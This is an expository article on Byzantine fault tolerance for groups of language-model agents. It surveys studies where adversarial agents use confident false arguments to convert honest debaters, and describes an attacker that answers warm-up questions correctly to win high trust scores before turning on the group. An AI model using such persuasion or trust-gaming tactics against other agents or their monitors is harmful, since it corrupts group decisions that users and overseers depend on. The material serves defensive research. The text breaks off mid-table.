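# Byzantine fault tolerance in groups of language-model agents that can be persuaded

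## The one-third bound and what it assumes about honest nodes

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision even if some of them behave arbitrarily, for example by crashing, sending nonsense, lying, or colluding. It matters wherever several machines store the same data or control the same equipment and none of them can be fully trusted. The theory dates from around 1980. Its best-known result is that, under the most common assumptions about the network, a group of n nodes can tolerate f misbehaving nodes only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so fewer than a third of the group may misbehave.

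Developers now also build groups of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads incoming messages, reasons in text and answers with a proposal or a vote. Several research teams have applied the classical protocols and their one-third bound to such groups. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, while an honest agent follows the protocol, whether or not its answers are correct. An honest processor in the classical theory can't be persuaded, because it only copies and counts. But an honest language-model agent may read a well-made false argument from a Byzantine agent and adopt its conclusion. It is then a persuaded agent, which is still honest but is wrong because of messages from others. How useful the bound is in that case depends on what its proofs require of honest nodes.

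### Three generals and one traitor

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) starts with redundant processors that must synchronise their clocks or agree on a sensor reading. If no processor is faulty, they can exchange their values and average them. But a single faulty processor can report different values to different processors, which then compute different averages. Sending different messages to different recipients in the same round is called equivocation, and it causes most of the difficulty in reaching agreement.

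Two years later, the same three researchers retold the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) as a story about divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Lamport explains in his note on the paper that he had learned from the fame of the "dining philosophers", another computing puzzle, that a story can draw attention to a problem.

In the story, a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and some of these people, possibly including the commander, are traitors. Two conditions must hold. The first is agreement, the property that all honest agents decide the same value. In the story, this means all loyal lieutenants obey the same order. The second is a validity condition, which ties the decided value to the honest agents' inputs or to some stated test. Here, it requires every loyal lieutenant to obey the commander's order if the commander is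 loyal. A usable protocol also needs liveness, the property that the group eventually reaches a decision, because otherwise it could satisfy agreement by never deciding anything.

With three generals and one traitor, no protocol can guarantee both validity and agreement. Suppose the only possible orders are "attack" and "retreat". A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2, now loyal, truthfully reports a retreat order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning with the lieutenants swapped, Lieutenant 2 must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things, which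 violates agreement.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof, which shows that even an unlimited number of message rounds would not help. The result extends to larger groups by contradiction. Suppose a protocol let 3f nodes withstand f traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating a third of the nodes. One traitorous general would corrupt at most f simulated nodes, which the protocol can withstand, so the three generals would have solved a problem that has no solution. Therefore n must be at least 3f + 1. This bound describes the worst case. Below it, every protocol can be defeated by some strategy of the traitors, but a particular set of traitors may not find that strategy.

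Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement despite one traitor. Each lieutenant forwards the order he received to the other two and takes the majority of the three values he then holds. If the commander is loyal and sends v, each loyal lieutenant receives v from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is v even though the traitor may send something else. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay faithfully, so they end up with the same three values even if he sent each of them a different order. They therefore make the same decision, using the majority value or, if there is none, a default such as "retreat".

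With more traitors, the relaying becomes recursive. Distributing one order among n nodes, f of them traitors, takes f + 1 rounds and up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. For ten nodes and three traitors, that is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. A loyal lieutenant still only copies values, counts them and applies a rule that everyone shares.

### Quorums of seven among ten

Later protocols replace most of the nested relaying with votes. A quorum is a set of votes large enough to make a decision binding. In a group of ten nodes, of which up to three may be Byzantine, the quorum is seven. The Byzantine nodes may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than seven votes might wait forever. Any two sets of seven nodes share at least four, because their sizes add up to fourteen and there are only ten nodes. At most three of the shared nodes are Byzantine, so at least one is honest,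 and an honest node votes only once on a given question. Two conflicting decisions therefore cannot both collect seven votes.

Nine nodes are too few to tolerate three Byzantine ones. The group can count on only six votes, and two sets of six may share just three nodes, which could all be Byzantine and vote differently in each set. Raising the quorum to seven makes the overlap large enough, but then the three Byzantine nodes can block every decision by staying silent. In general, two quorums of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f nodes, which exceeds f exactly when n ≥ 3f + 1. The proof by Pease and colleagues contains an early form of this argument. They look for sets of more than (n + f)/2 nodes, which means at least seven for ten nodes and three faults.

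Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, implemented this in a replicated file system that ran only 3% slower than an unreplicated one. One replica, the primary, gives each request a place in the sequence, and the replicas exchange two rounds of votes before they execute it. A replica moves on from the first round once 2f + 1 replicas, counting the primary, have backed the same request for the same place, which is again seven for f = 3. The client waits for f + 1 identical replies, four in this case, because at least one of them must come from an honest replica.

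The proof requires only one thing of the honest node in the overlap, which is that it not vote twice on the same question. Its reasons for voting as it did don't matter. An agent that accepted a false answer from a Byzantine agent therefore still protects agreement, as long as it votes only once. An agent that votes, then reads a persuasive message and casts an opposite vote on the same question breaks this requirement, even if it means well.

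### What timing and signatures change

Lamport and colleagues prove the bound for a network in which every message arrives intact, the recipient knows who sent it, and the recipient can detect that a message is missing. The last condition requires a synchronous network, meaning one with a known upper limit on delivery time, so that a recipient who has received nothing by the deadline knows a message is missing. The messages are unsigned (the paper calls them "oral"), so a traitor can misreport what someone else told him.

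Signatures prevent traitors from misreporting the commander's order. In the signed protocol, the commander signs his order, each lieutenant adds a signature and passes it on, and everyone collects the distinct orders that carry the commander's genuine signature. With three generals and a treacherous commander, both lieutenants end up with an "attack" and a "retreat" that he signed. They know he is the traitor, and they reach the same decision because they apply the same fixed rule to the two orders. In a synchronous network, this works for any number of traitors.

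That result, which is often quoted too broadly, concerns passing on one commander's order. Signatures help less when every node brings its own value and the group must decide v whenever all honest nodes start with v. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) gives a short proof that this task requires n > 2f even with signatures. Suppose five of ten nodes propose 0 and the other five propose 1. The group must decide 0 if the first five are the honest ones, and 1 if the second five are. The messages can be identical in both cases, because the Byzantine nodes can follow the protocol exactly from an input of their choosing, without forging or equivocating. The note on Microsoft Research's page for the 1980 paper gives the matching figure of 2f + 1 processors with digital signatures. Ten nodes in a synchronous network can therefore tolerate four Byzantine members with signatures,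 compared with three without.

Real networks can rarely guarantee a delivery deadline at all times. Earlier work had shown that in a fully asynchronous network, where delay has no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one node may crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defined the intermediate model that most practical protocols now assume, in which either a limit on delay exists but is unknown, or a known limit holds only after some unknown time. This model again requires n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures.

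Their proof divides the nodes into three groups. With nine nodes and f = 3, for example, groups P, Q and R have three nodes each. The nodes in P start with 0, those in R start with 1, and those in Q are Byzantine. Messages between P and R are very slow. To P, the silence of R looks like three crashed nodes, which the protocol has to tolerate, so P cannot wait for them indefinitely. Q tells P that it started with 0 and tells R that it started with 1, so P decides 0 and R decides 1. The nodes in Q sign all these statements with their own keys and forge nothing. The messages between P and R would reveal that Q made conflicting claims, but they arrive after both groups have decided. In a synchronous network, P would have known how long to wait for them.

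In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the honest replicas stay in agreement however long messages are delayed. Only liveness depends on timing, and it requires only the mild condition that delays do not keep growing faster than elapsed time.

For persuasion, the exact threshold matters less than what a signature certifies. A signature establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so a misleading argument signed by its real author passes both checks. Pease and colleagues state that a faulty processor in their signed protocol may still lie about its own value.

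### Valid does not mean true

The formal conditions called "validity" are narrower than the correctness the word suggests, and they vary between papers. Dwork and colleagues distinguish two. Weak unanimity requires the group to decide v if all nodes start with v and none is faulty. Strong unanimity requires it whenever all honest nodes start with v, whatever the Byzantine nodes do. Many later authors call the second condition strong validity, but *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) uses that name for the requirement that at least one honest node proposed the decided value. These two meanings of strong validity differ when there are more than two options. If the honest nodes are split between A and B, strong unanimity would let the group decide C, which only a Byzantine node proposed, but the 2025 condition would not.

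External validity is a different kind of condition, which admits only values that pass an external test. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) leaves the choice of test to the application. The one-third bound does not depend on any one of these definitions. In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit and colleagues (2023) classified validity conditions in general for partially synchronous networks and found that when n ≤ 3f, the only achievable ones are trivial, meaning that some fixed decision would always satisfy them.

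Unanimity conditions test whether the decision matches the honest nodes' starting values, not whether it is correct. Suppose ten agents must decide which of two changes, A or B, broke a piece of software. B did, but all seven honest agents start out believing it was A. Strong unanimity then requires the group to decide A. If the three Byzantine agents voted for B, a protocol that let them prevail would violate its specification, even though B is the right answer.

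The founders of the field knew that agreement does not guarantee a correct value. Lamport and colleagues observe that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem can only ensure that all processors use the same value. Their example is a missile defence system, for which they recommend redundant radars as well as redundant computers. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, in which case the honest replicas will all store the same garbage.

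"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) began with a more ambitious requirement: a small number of traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. The paper declined to define "bad". It proposed a majority vote over the generals' opinions and argued that a few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad.

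This is reasonable for generals who observe the enemy, form an opinion and then report it, but much less so for agents that read one another's arguments before they vote. Suppose six of the seven honest agents start with the correct answer and one starts with the wrong answer, which the three Byzantine agents also back. The correct answer wins by six votes to four. If the Byzantine agents first persuade two honest agents to switch, it loses by four votes to six. There are still only three Byzantine agents, and every honest agent still accepts the same final count. Strong unanimity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when all honest agents start with the same value. The Byzantine agents also created the near-even split among honest agents that was supposed to excuse the outcome.

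### A model that votes and a model that runs the protocol

How much of the theory carries over to language-model agents depends on what the model controls. In one design, ordinary fixed code runs the protocol. The code signs messages, counts votes, checks for quorums and refuses to send a second vote, while the model only supplies an input or a yes-or-no judgment. A persuaded model can give the code a false vote but cannot make it miscount. Agreement still holds under the usual conditions on n, f and the network, but the decision may be false. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call a wrong judgment by a participant that fully complies with the protocol an epistemic fault.

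*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) belongs to this family. It places a formal n ≥ 3f + 1 protocol around model outputs and has distinct nodes sign a certificate for an aggregate computed from embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning. According to the paper, most work on collaborating language models has no consensus protocol in the fault-tolerance sense and normally assumes a trusted coordinator or well-meaning participants.

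Even when fixed code runs each node, designers must take care to keep the model out of steps that the proofs assume are deterministic. Castro and Liskov require that every replica start in the same state and that the same operation, with the same arguments, always produce the same result. A language model that samples its words does not meet this requirement. If each replica answered a client's request by querying its own model, honest replicas could return differently worded answers, and the client might never collect the four identical replies it needs. It is cleaner to treat each model's output as an input to the code. The node queries its model once and records the result, and the code handles a fixed string from then on.

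External validity can make agreement depend on truth again, but only to the extent that the test is mechanical. If the agents propose a patch and the test runs a fixed test suite in a fixed environment, every honest node gets the same result and no argument from a colleague can change it, though the suite may miss the bug. He and Yu consider cases where no such test is available, or where it would cost too much, and a committee of models has to judge instead. The judges can then be persuaded or make the same mistake. Shared mistakes were also a problem for classical systems. Castro and Liskov assumed that nodes fail independently, and they conceded in the conclusion of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that their approach cannot mask a software error present in all replicas.

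Other systems give the model a larger role. The model receives the rules of the consensus game in its prompt, along with the other agents' latest messages, and writes its agent's next proposal. It serves as the update rule, which turns the messages an agent has received into its next message or vote. The classical theorems do not directly cover this arrangement. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly, and Dwork and colleagues model each processor as a deterministic machine with a specified transition for every state. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), which tests such agents, says it is unclear how the guarantees translate to stochastic, prompt-driven models.

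Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that the theorem guarantees that a correct algorithm exists when n ≥ 3f + 1, not that an arbitrary update policy will achieve agreement. Their prompted agents failed to agree in groups well inside the bound. This is consistent with the theory, because nobody had shown that the agents were running an algorithm the theorem covers. Fixed code in front of the model, such as a trimming filter that discards the most extreme values, can bring the agents' behavior closer to such an algorithm, but whether the guarantee then applies depends on what the model does with the remaining values.

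Counting every agent that departs from the algorithm as Byzantine, whatever its motives, may not be enough to rescue the bound for persuadable agents. Under this definition, a lieutenant in the four-general procedure who finds the commander's explanation so convincing that he leaves the contrary order out of his report counts as a second traitor, and the group can tolerate only one. He and Yu accept a similar reduction, for validators that endorse something false, as possibly sound and conservative, but they object that it blurs threats to safety with threats to liveness. A more basic difficulty seems to be that the designer fixes f in advance, while the number of persuaded agents depends on what the Byzantine ones write during the run. If each of three Byzantine agents persuades one honest agent to break the protocol, there are six faults, and the group needs nineteen members instead of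 ten. The nine additional members can read the same messages, so they may be persuaded too.

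## A persuasive member in a debate among agents

The number of honest agents that a Byzantine agent can persuade has to be measured by experiment. Most of the experiments use multi-agent debate, in which several agents first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent reads the others' latest answers and arguments and may revise its own. The group's final answer is usually decided by majority vote. The language model serves as the rule by which each agent updates its answer, so a Byzantine debater only has to send everyone the same wrong answer with a plausible argument.

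### What one Byzantine debater costs the group

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), an early study by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that one adversary could lower the accuracy of the other models by up to 30%, and that adding agents or rounds did little to prevent this. The models it tested are long out of date, but newer models still have the problem.

In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues tested a single adversarial agent whose only means of attack was coherent, confident and misleading argument. The agent lowered the system's accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. The rise in false consensus is more worrying for fault tolerance, because a user who sees only the outcome can't tell whether the group agreed on a right answer or a wrong one. Larger groups, longer debates and simple defensive prompts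 did not reliably help. Two common ways of improving a model's answers (sampling several candidates to keep the best, and looking up documents to support them) could make matters worse by making flawed arguments more credible.

Another team, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), reproduced the attack on a different system in *Persuasion from Within*. They ran three-round debates between three honest agents and one Byzantine agent on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and answered 68.9% of the questions correctly without an attack and 56.4% under the method of Kraidia and colleagues. The loss was 12.5 percentage points, or 18% of the original accuracy, and both figures fall in the lower part of the published range.

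An attacker that Ju and colleagues trained for the purpose reduced accuracy to 25.4%, although it ran on a smaller model than its targets. This result matters for the other figures in this field because the classical bound covers the worst that Byzantine nodes could do, while most experiments measure what a model does when a prompt tells it to mislead. The difference between 56% accuracy with a prompted attacker and 25% with a trained one gives some idea of how large that gap can be, and there is no reason to think that 25% is the lowest accuracy an attacker could cause.

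The same research group has also studied a game in which no answer is right or wrong, so an attacker can only threaten liveness. Three honest agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 on a line and try to gather at one position within ten rounds. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o as the honest agents, consensus fell from 95% of games to 86% with a prompted attacker and to 83–84% with trained ones. The paper describes these results as preliminary, and they are noisy. In one of the ten mixes of agent personalities, with 50 games per condition, consensus was more frequent with an attacker than without. The later study by Ju and colleagues found a much larger drop on Qwen3.5-9B, from 46% to 14%. But these agents failed to reach consensus in more than half of games even without an attacker, and an attacker that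 merely announced random positions lowered the rate to 30%, so persuasion can account for only part of the drop.

### Counting the converts

To count faults, one needs to know how many honest agents gave up a right answer because of what a Byzantine agent wrote. A loss of accuracy doesn't give this number, and counting all changed answers overstates it, since agents also change their answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured how often models changed their answers after only reflecting on them. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

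Some of the changed answers are also improvements. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges in which a user objects to an answer, using eleven frontier models, and compared each with a control that left the objection out. They found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The rate of changed answers alone doesn't distinguish these behaviors. The objections came from a user rather than a fellow agent, but changed answers in a debate are hard to interpret for the same reason.

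Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, come closer to a usable count. They ran five-round debates among three agents and measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at the start. On hard mathematics problems, an adversary raised this rate from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4.1's rate on the same benchmark barely changed, from 8.7% to 9.1%, but its rate on science problems rose from 0.4% to 7.3%. The comparison somewhat understates the adversary's effect, because the debates without an adversary had three honest agents who could end up wrong, while those with one had only two.

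*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of conversions per attacker. In its experiments, one attacker debated with five honest agents for ten rounds on questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. The experiments used only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present, and measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Averaged over six models, this share was 33% when every agent could read every other agent's messages, 65% when the attacker was at the hub of a star network and all messages passed through it, and 24% when the attacker was at one of the star's outer points. With five honest agents, these shares amount to about 1.7, 3.3 and 1.2 conversions per attacker.

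Those averages hide large differences between models. In one set of tests across the three layouts, the attacker converted 9% of honest agents running GPT-OSS-120B, 19% of those running GPT-5 mini and 49% of those running Ministral-3-14B. Speaking order also matters when agents take turns. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed an honest but misinformed agent in three-agent debates. Its peers adopted its answer in 0–17% of cases when it spoke first and 24–62% when it spoke last.

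The quality of an argument is also a poor guide to whether it will persuade. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested one model's influence on another that had begun with the correct answer. In one set of trials, the persuader succeeded 46% of the time without showing its reasoning, 66% when it showed its reasoning, and 62% when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning. Using unrelated models' reasoning on the same question reduced success to 32%, so content had some effect, but length alone seems to explain much of the persuasion. Targets that reasoned before replying resisted better, by 3 to 10 percentage points on average.

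No study found so far counts how many agents each Byzantine agent converts in groups built from the strongest models of 2026. The nearest measurements concern pairs of models. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no statistically detectable effect, though one of the estimates was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 moved clearly towards the persuader in two of the three test environments, but in the third GPT-5.4 Mini did not move at all and Gemma 4 moved away from the persuader. These effect estimates do not give a number of converts. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 21% of cases when it read wrong counterarguments and in 24% when the researchers selected the most effective ones. Some models evidently resist false messages, but a designer can't assume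 that a given model will.

### Persuaded agents as faults

Suppose that each Byzantine agent persuades at most k honest ones, and that the designer counts all of them as faulty. There are then f(1 + k) faults, and the classical bound becomes

n ≥ 3f(1 + k) + 1.

At k = 2, the group needs 9f + 1 members, and the share of Byzantine agents it can tolerate falls from about one third to about one ninth. To tolerate three Byzantine agents, the group would need 28 members instead of 10. At the 1.7 conversions that Abedini and colleagues measured in fully connected groups, the tolerable share is about one eighth.

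*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) sets a precedent for this way of counting. It uses "Byzantine" more broadly than the classical papers do, to include agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of errors, limited ability or uncertainty. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, instead classes an agent as honest even if a counterparty's wording changes its report while the facts stay the same. He and Yu likewise set a separate limit for invalid endorsements by agents outside the Byzantine set.

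If fixed code casts the votes, counting a persuaded agent as fully Byzantine is conservative. The persuaded agent takes a vote away from the right answer, but it can't help two conflicting answers win, as a Byzantine agent could by sending different votes to different agents.

A simple count shows how much this difference is worth. Suppose every honest agent that nobody has persuaded votes for the right answer. There are at least n − f(1 + k) such agents, and the quorum q must be no larger than that, or the other agents could block the right answer by withholding their votes from it. The overlap of two quorums, at least 2q − n members, must still exceed f, the number of agents that may vote twice. Setting q = n − f(1 + k) in the condition 2q − n > f gives

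n ≥ (3 + 2k)f + 1.

At k = 2, the group needs 7f + 1 members instead of 9f + 1. With one Byzantine agent and eight members, the quorum is five, which the five unpersuaded agents can reach but the other three cannot. Any two quorums share at least two members, and at most one of them is Byzantine. The calculation covers a single vote and is not a proof for a complete protocol. If the model runs the protocol itself and may vote twice, the group needs 9f + 1 members.

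Both formulas are less cautious about k, which they treat as a known constant. Persuaded agents may repeat the false argument and persuade others, so k has to include conversions at second and third hand. When Zhao and colleagues passed arguments along chains of agents, the influence sometimes grew and sometimes shrank on the way. The number of converts may also grow with the group. If the Byzantine agents convert a fixed share p of the honest agents, and not a fixed number, the total of faults is f + p(n − f). The requirement n ≥ 3[f + p(n − f)] + 1 then rearranges to

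n(1 − 3p) ≥ 3f(1 − p) + 1,

which no group size satisfies once p reaches one third. The average in the fully connected groups of Abedini and colleagues was 33%. Under the lighter count, which allows for the fact that persuaded agents don't equivocate, the limit is one half. Whether more members help therefore depends on whether the number of converts grows as fast as the group.

Classical theory already includes an adaptive adversary, which can watch the messages during a run before choosing which nodes to corrupt. It can corrupt at most f nodes in total. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* instead lets its adversary read all the honest broadcasts of a round before submitting its own, but keeps the same cap. When agents can be persuaded, f limits only how many the attacker controls from the start, and nothing in the protocol limits how many others the attacker persuades.

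The adaptive adversary is stronger in another respect. It gains full control of a corrupted node and can equivocate in that node's name, whereas a persuaded agent still follows the protocol, and another agent may argue it back to the right answer. A suitable protocol executed by fixed code keeps its classical guarantee as long as the total number of faults stays within the bound, however those faults arose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because compromise can spread during a run.

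### One stubborn agent among agreeable ones

Conversion counts record only whether each honest agent was converted. Abedini and colleagues instead track gradual changes of opinion using the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its first opinion, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The agents in their experiments argue in ordinary language rather than computing this average, and the researchers fit the equation to the agents' reported beliefs afterwards.

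A simple case has an exact solution. Let 0 stand for the right answer and 1 for the adversary's answer. All honest agents start at 0, and the adversary never moves from 1. Let w be the weight of the adversary in the average opinion that honest agents hear, with the remaining 1 − w going to the honest agents themselves. Let λ be an honest agent's susceptibility, meaning the weight that it ultimately gives to this average, with 1 − λ going to its own first answer. Once opinions have settled, every honest agent holds the same opinion x, which must satisfy

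x = (1 − λ) · 0 + λ[w · 1 + (1 − w)x].

Solving for x gives

x = λw / (1 − λ(1 − w)).

The same result follows from Abedini and colleagues' general solution for fully connected groups, which uses ψ in place of λ. The table shows how far the honest agents end up moving towards the adversary.

| Susceptibility λ | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 47% | 64% |
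| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With w = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the adversary's direct pull accounts for only 9 percentage points of the 47% shift. The rest comes from the honest agents, who have all moved a little and now influence one another. If they keep no extra weight on their current opinions, each round's movement is 81% of the previous round's, so the shift grows as 9 + 7.3 + 5.9 and so on toward 47%. At λ = 0.5, each round's movement is only 45% of the previous round's, so the shift soon stops growing.

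At λ = 1, the agents give no weight to their first answers. The adversary is then the only participant with a fixed position, and the others eventually converge on it, however small the adversary's weight. With w = 0.1, and again no extra weight on current opinions, the honest agents have moved 27% of the way to that position after three rounds, 65% after ten and over 99% after fifty. Longer debates therefore favour the adversary in this model.

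Anchoring an agent to its first answer changes the answer it ends up with, while making it slower to change its mind only delays the adversary's success. An agent that keeps half of its current opinion in every round but gives no weight to its first answer still has λ = 1, so it reaches the adversary's answer, though later than a more impulsive agent. Abedini and colleagues suggest strengthening the anchor with strict instructions or grounding in verified databases.

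The model also shows how a small increase in influence can suddenly change the vote. Suppose there are two options and each agent votes for the one it considers more likely. An honest agent then changes its vote when its shift exceeds one half, which happens when w > (1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.11. If w rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the shift grows only from 47% to 52%, but the number of honest agents who change their votes goes from none to all, because the model treats them as identical. In a real group the agents would differ and the change would be less abrupt, though it might be almost as abrupt in a group of copies of one model.

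The adversary's share of attention may explain why the experiments disagree about larger groups. If honest agents divide their attention equally, each new member reduces the adversary's weight, and anchored agents become safer. If the adversary keeps a fixed share by being more assertive or occupying the hub, adding members helps much less. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four to eight agents, though occupying the hub remained an advantage. Kraidia and colleagues found no reliable benefit from larger groups, and the attack by Ju and colleagues still worked against eight honest agents in the game on a line. These experiments used different models, tasks and attackers, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

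Abedini and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the adversary's weight matters. In their setup, a central operator scored each agent on ten warm-up questions and told the others how far to trust it. This worked well against an ordinary attacker. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and only then turned against the group converted 95% of the honest GPT-OSS-120B agents, compared with 9% in groups without trust scores. The operator had in effect raised w for the attacker. Rechecking the agents on random questions during the main run reduced the conversion rate to 15%.

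When fitted to all ten rounds, the equation accounted for 85–98% of the variation in the language-model agents' reported beliefs, depending on the model and task. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77–97% of the variation in the last three. These results are good for such a simple equation, but opinions that settle smoothly are fairly easy to extrapolate, and the data are self-reported probabilities. The equation also has no term for whether an argument is true.

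That omission shows the drawback of anchoring. Suppose the honest agents all start with the wrong answer and the one stubborn participant is right. The formula is unchanged, so at λ = 0.5 and w = 0.1 the group moves only 9% of the way towards the truth. Such a group would forgo corrections like those seen in real debates. When Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with an honest agent from another model family, changes from a wrong answer to the right one rose from 1% to 27% of all first-round transitions. Final accuracy rose from 42% to 71%, though some of that gain may have come from the newcomer's own answers. But firmness is not a sign of accuracy. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three debaters. Another agent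 nevertheless cited Grok-4.20's reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing a verdict.

Agents may be able to resist persuasion more selectively. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned their honest agents to prefer the answer that each had given in the same debate without an attacker. An agent trained this way may still change its first answer after hearing from honest peers. The retrained agents scored 71.3% without an attack and 68.8% against the attacker that had reduced the original agents to 25.4%. They also withstood another research group's persuader, which was not used in their training. But nobody retrained either attacker against the new agents, as a determined adversary presumably would.

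## Agreeing on a number, with and without a filter

Agents debating a factual question have to find the right answer and agree with each other. In 2026, two teams studied agreement alone by having agents choose a common whole number between 0 and 50. Any number in that range was acceptable, so a Byzantine agent could not persuade the others of a wrong answer, and a failed game suggests a problem with coordination.

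### Fifty rounds to settle on an integer

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich gave every honest agent a random starting number. In each round, every agent read a summary of the previous round, with everyone's numbers and shortened explanations, then sent the whole group a new number and two to four sentences of reasoning. After all the numbers were in, each agent voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two thirds of all agents, including the Byzantine ones, voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

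A game counted as valid consensus if the agents voted to stop when all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. Voting to stop in any other state counted as invalid consensus. If the rounds ran out before enough agents voted to stop, the game counted as no consensus, which is a loss of liveness, even if all honest agents held the same number by then.

Fixed code would solve this game easily when every agent is honest. After one exchange, all agents hold the same list of numbers, so a shared rule such as "take the lowest" gives them all the same answer. The prompts contained no such rule, only an instruction to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. That instruction is little help when all the numbers on the list are different. Agents that change their numbers at the same time can also repeatedly fail to agree.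 If an agent proposing 12 and an agent proposing 30 each switch to the other's number, they are as far apart as before.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models from 2025, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Without any Byzantine agents, 41.6% of games ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. The researchers report 600 games in total, although 25 games in each of the twelve settings they describe would make 300.

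Some small models did better in the game on a line that Ju and colleagues used. Five of six other models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, reached consensus in more than 92% of games without an attacker. Those groups had only three honest agents, and their games ended once the agents met, without a vote. The ETH game may therefore be harder partly because it has larger groups and a stopping vote.

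The prompt also affected how often the agents reached consensus. When the researchers warned the Qwen3-14B agents that the network might contain Byzantine agents, 59.1% of games ended in valid consensus, although none of the agents were Byzantine. With a different prompt the rate was 75.4%, and the groups needed about half as many rounds. The researchers describe this second prompt as leaving out any mention of Byzantine agents, but the version in their appendix also assures the agents that everyone is honest and tells them to trust one another. The comparison is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and doesn't show what agents would do with neither. It does suggest that even a mild warning can reduce liveness when nobody is attacking, which matters because a designer might well tell agents to be wary of one another as a defence against persuasion.

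### One hold-out can block the vote

The ETH team then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The Byzantine agents could send any number with any explanation and adapt to what had happened so far, but they couldn't equivocate, impersonate others or suppress messages. Adding even one made successful games much rarer. Most failed games ran out of rounds, and few ended in invalid consensus.

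The stopping vote becomes harder to win as Byzantine agents join, because the threshold is two thirds of the whole group. The table assumes that Byzantine agents never vote to stop. Their prompt recommended voting to continue in most situations.

| Byzantine agents | Group size | Size required by n ≥ 3f + 1 | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hold out without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
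| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

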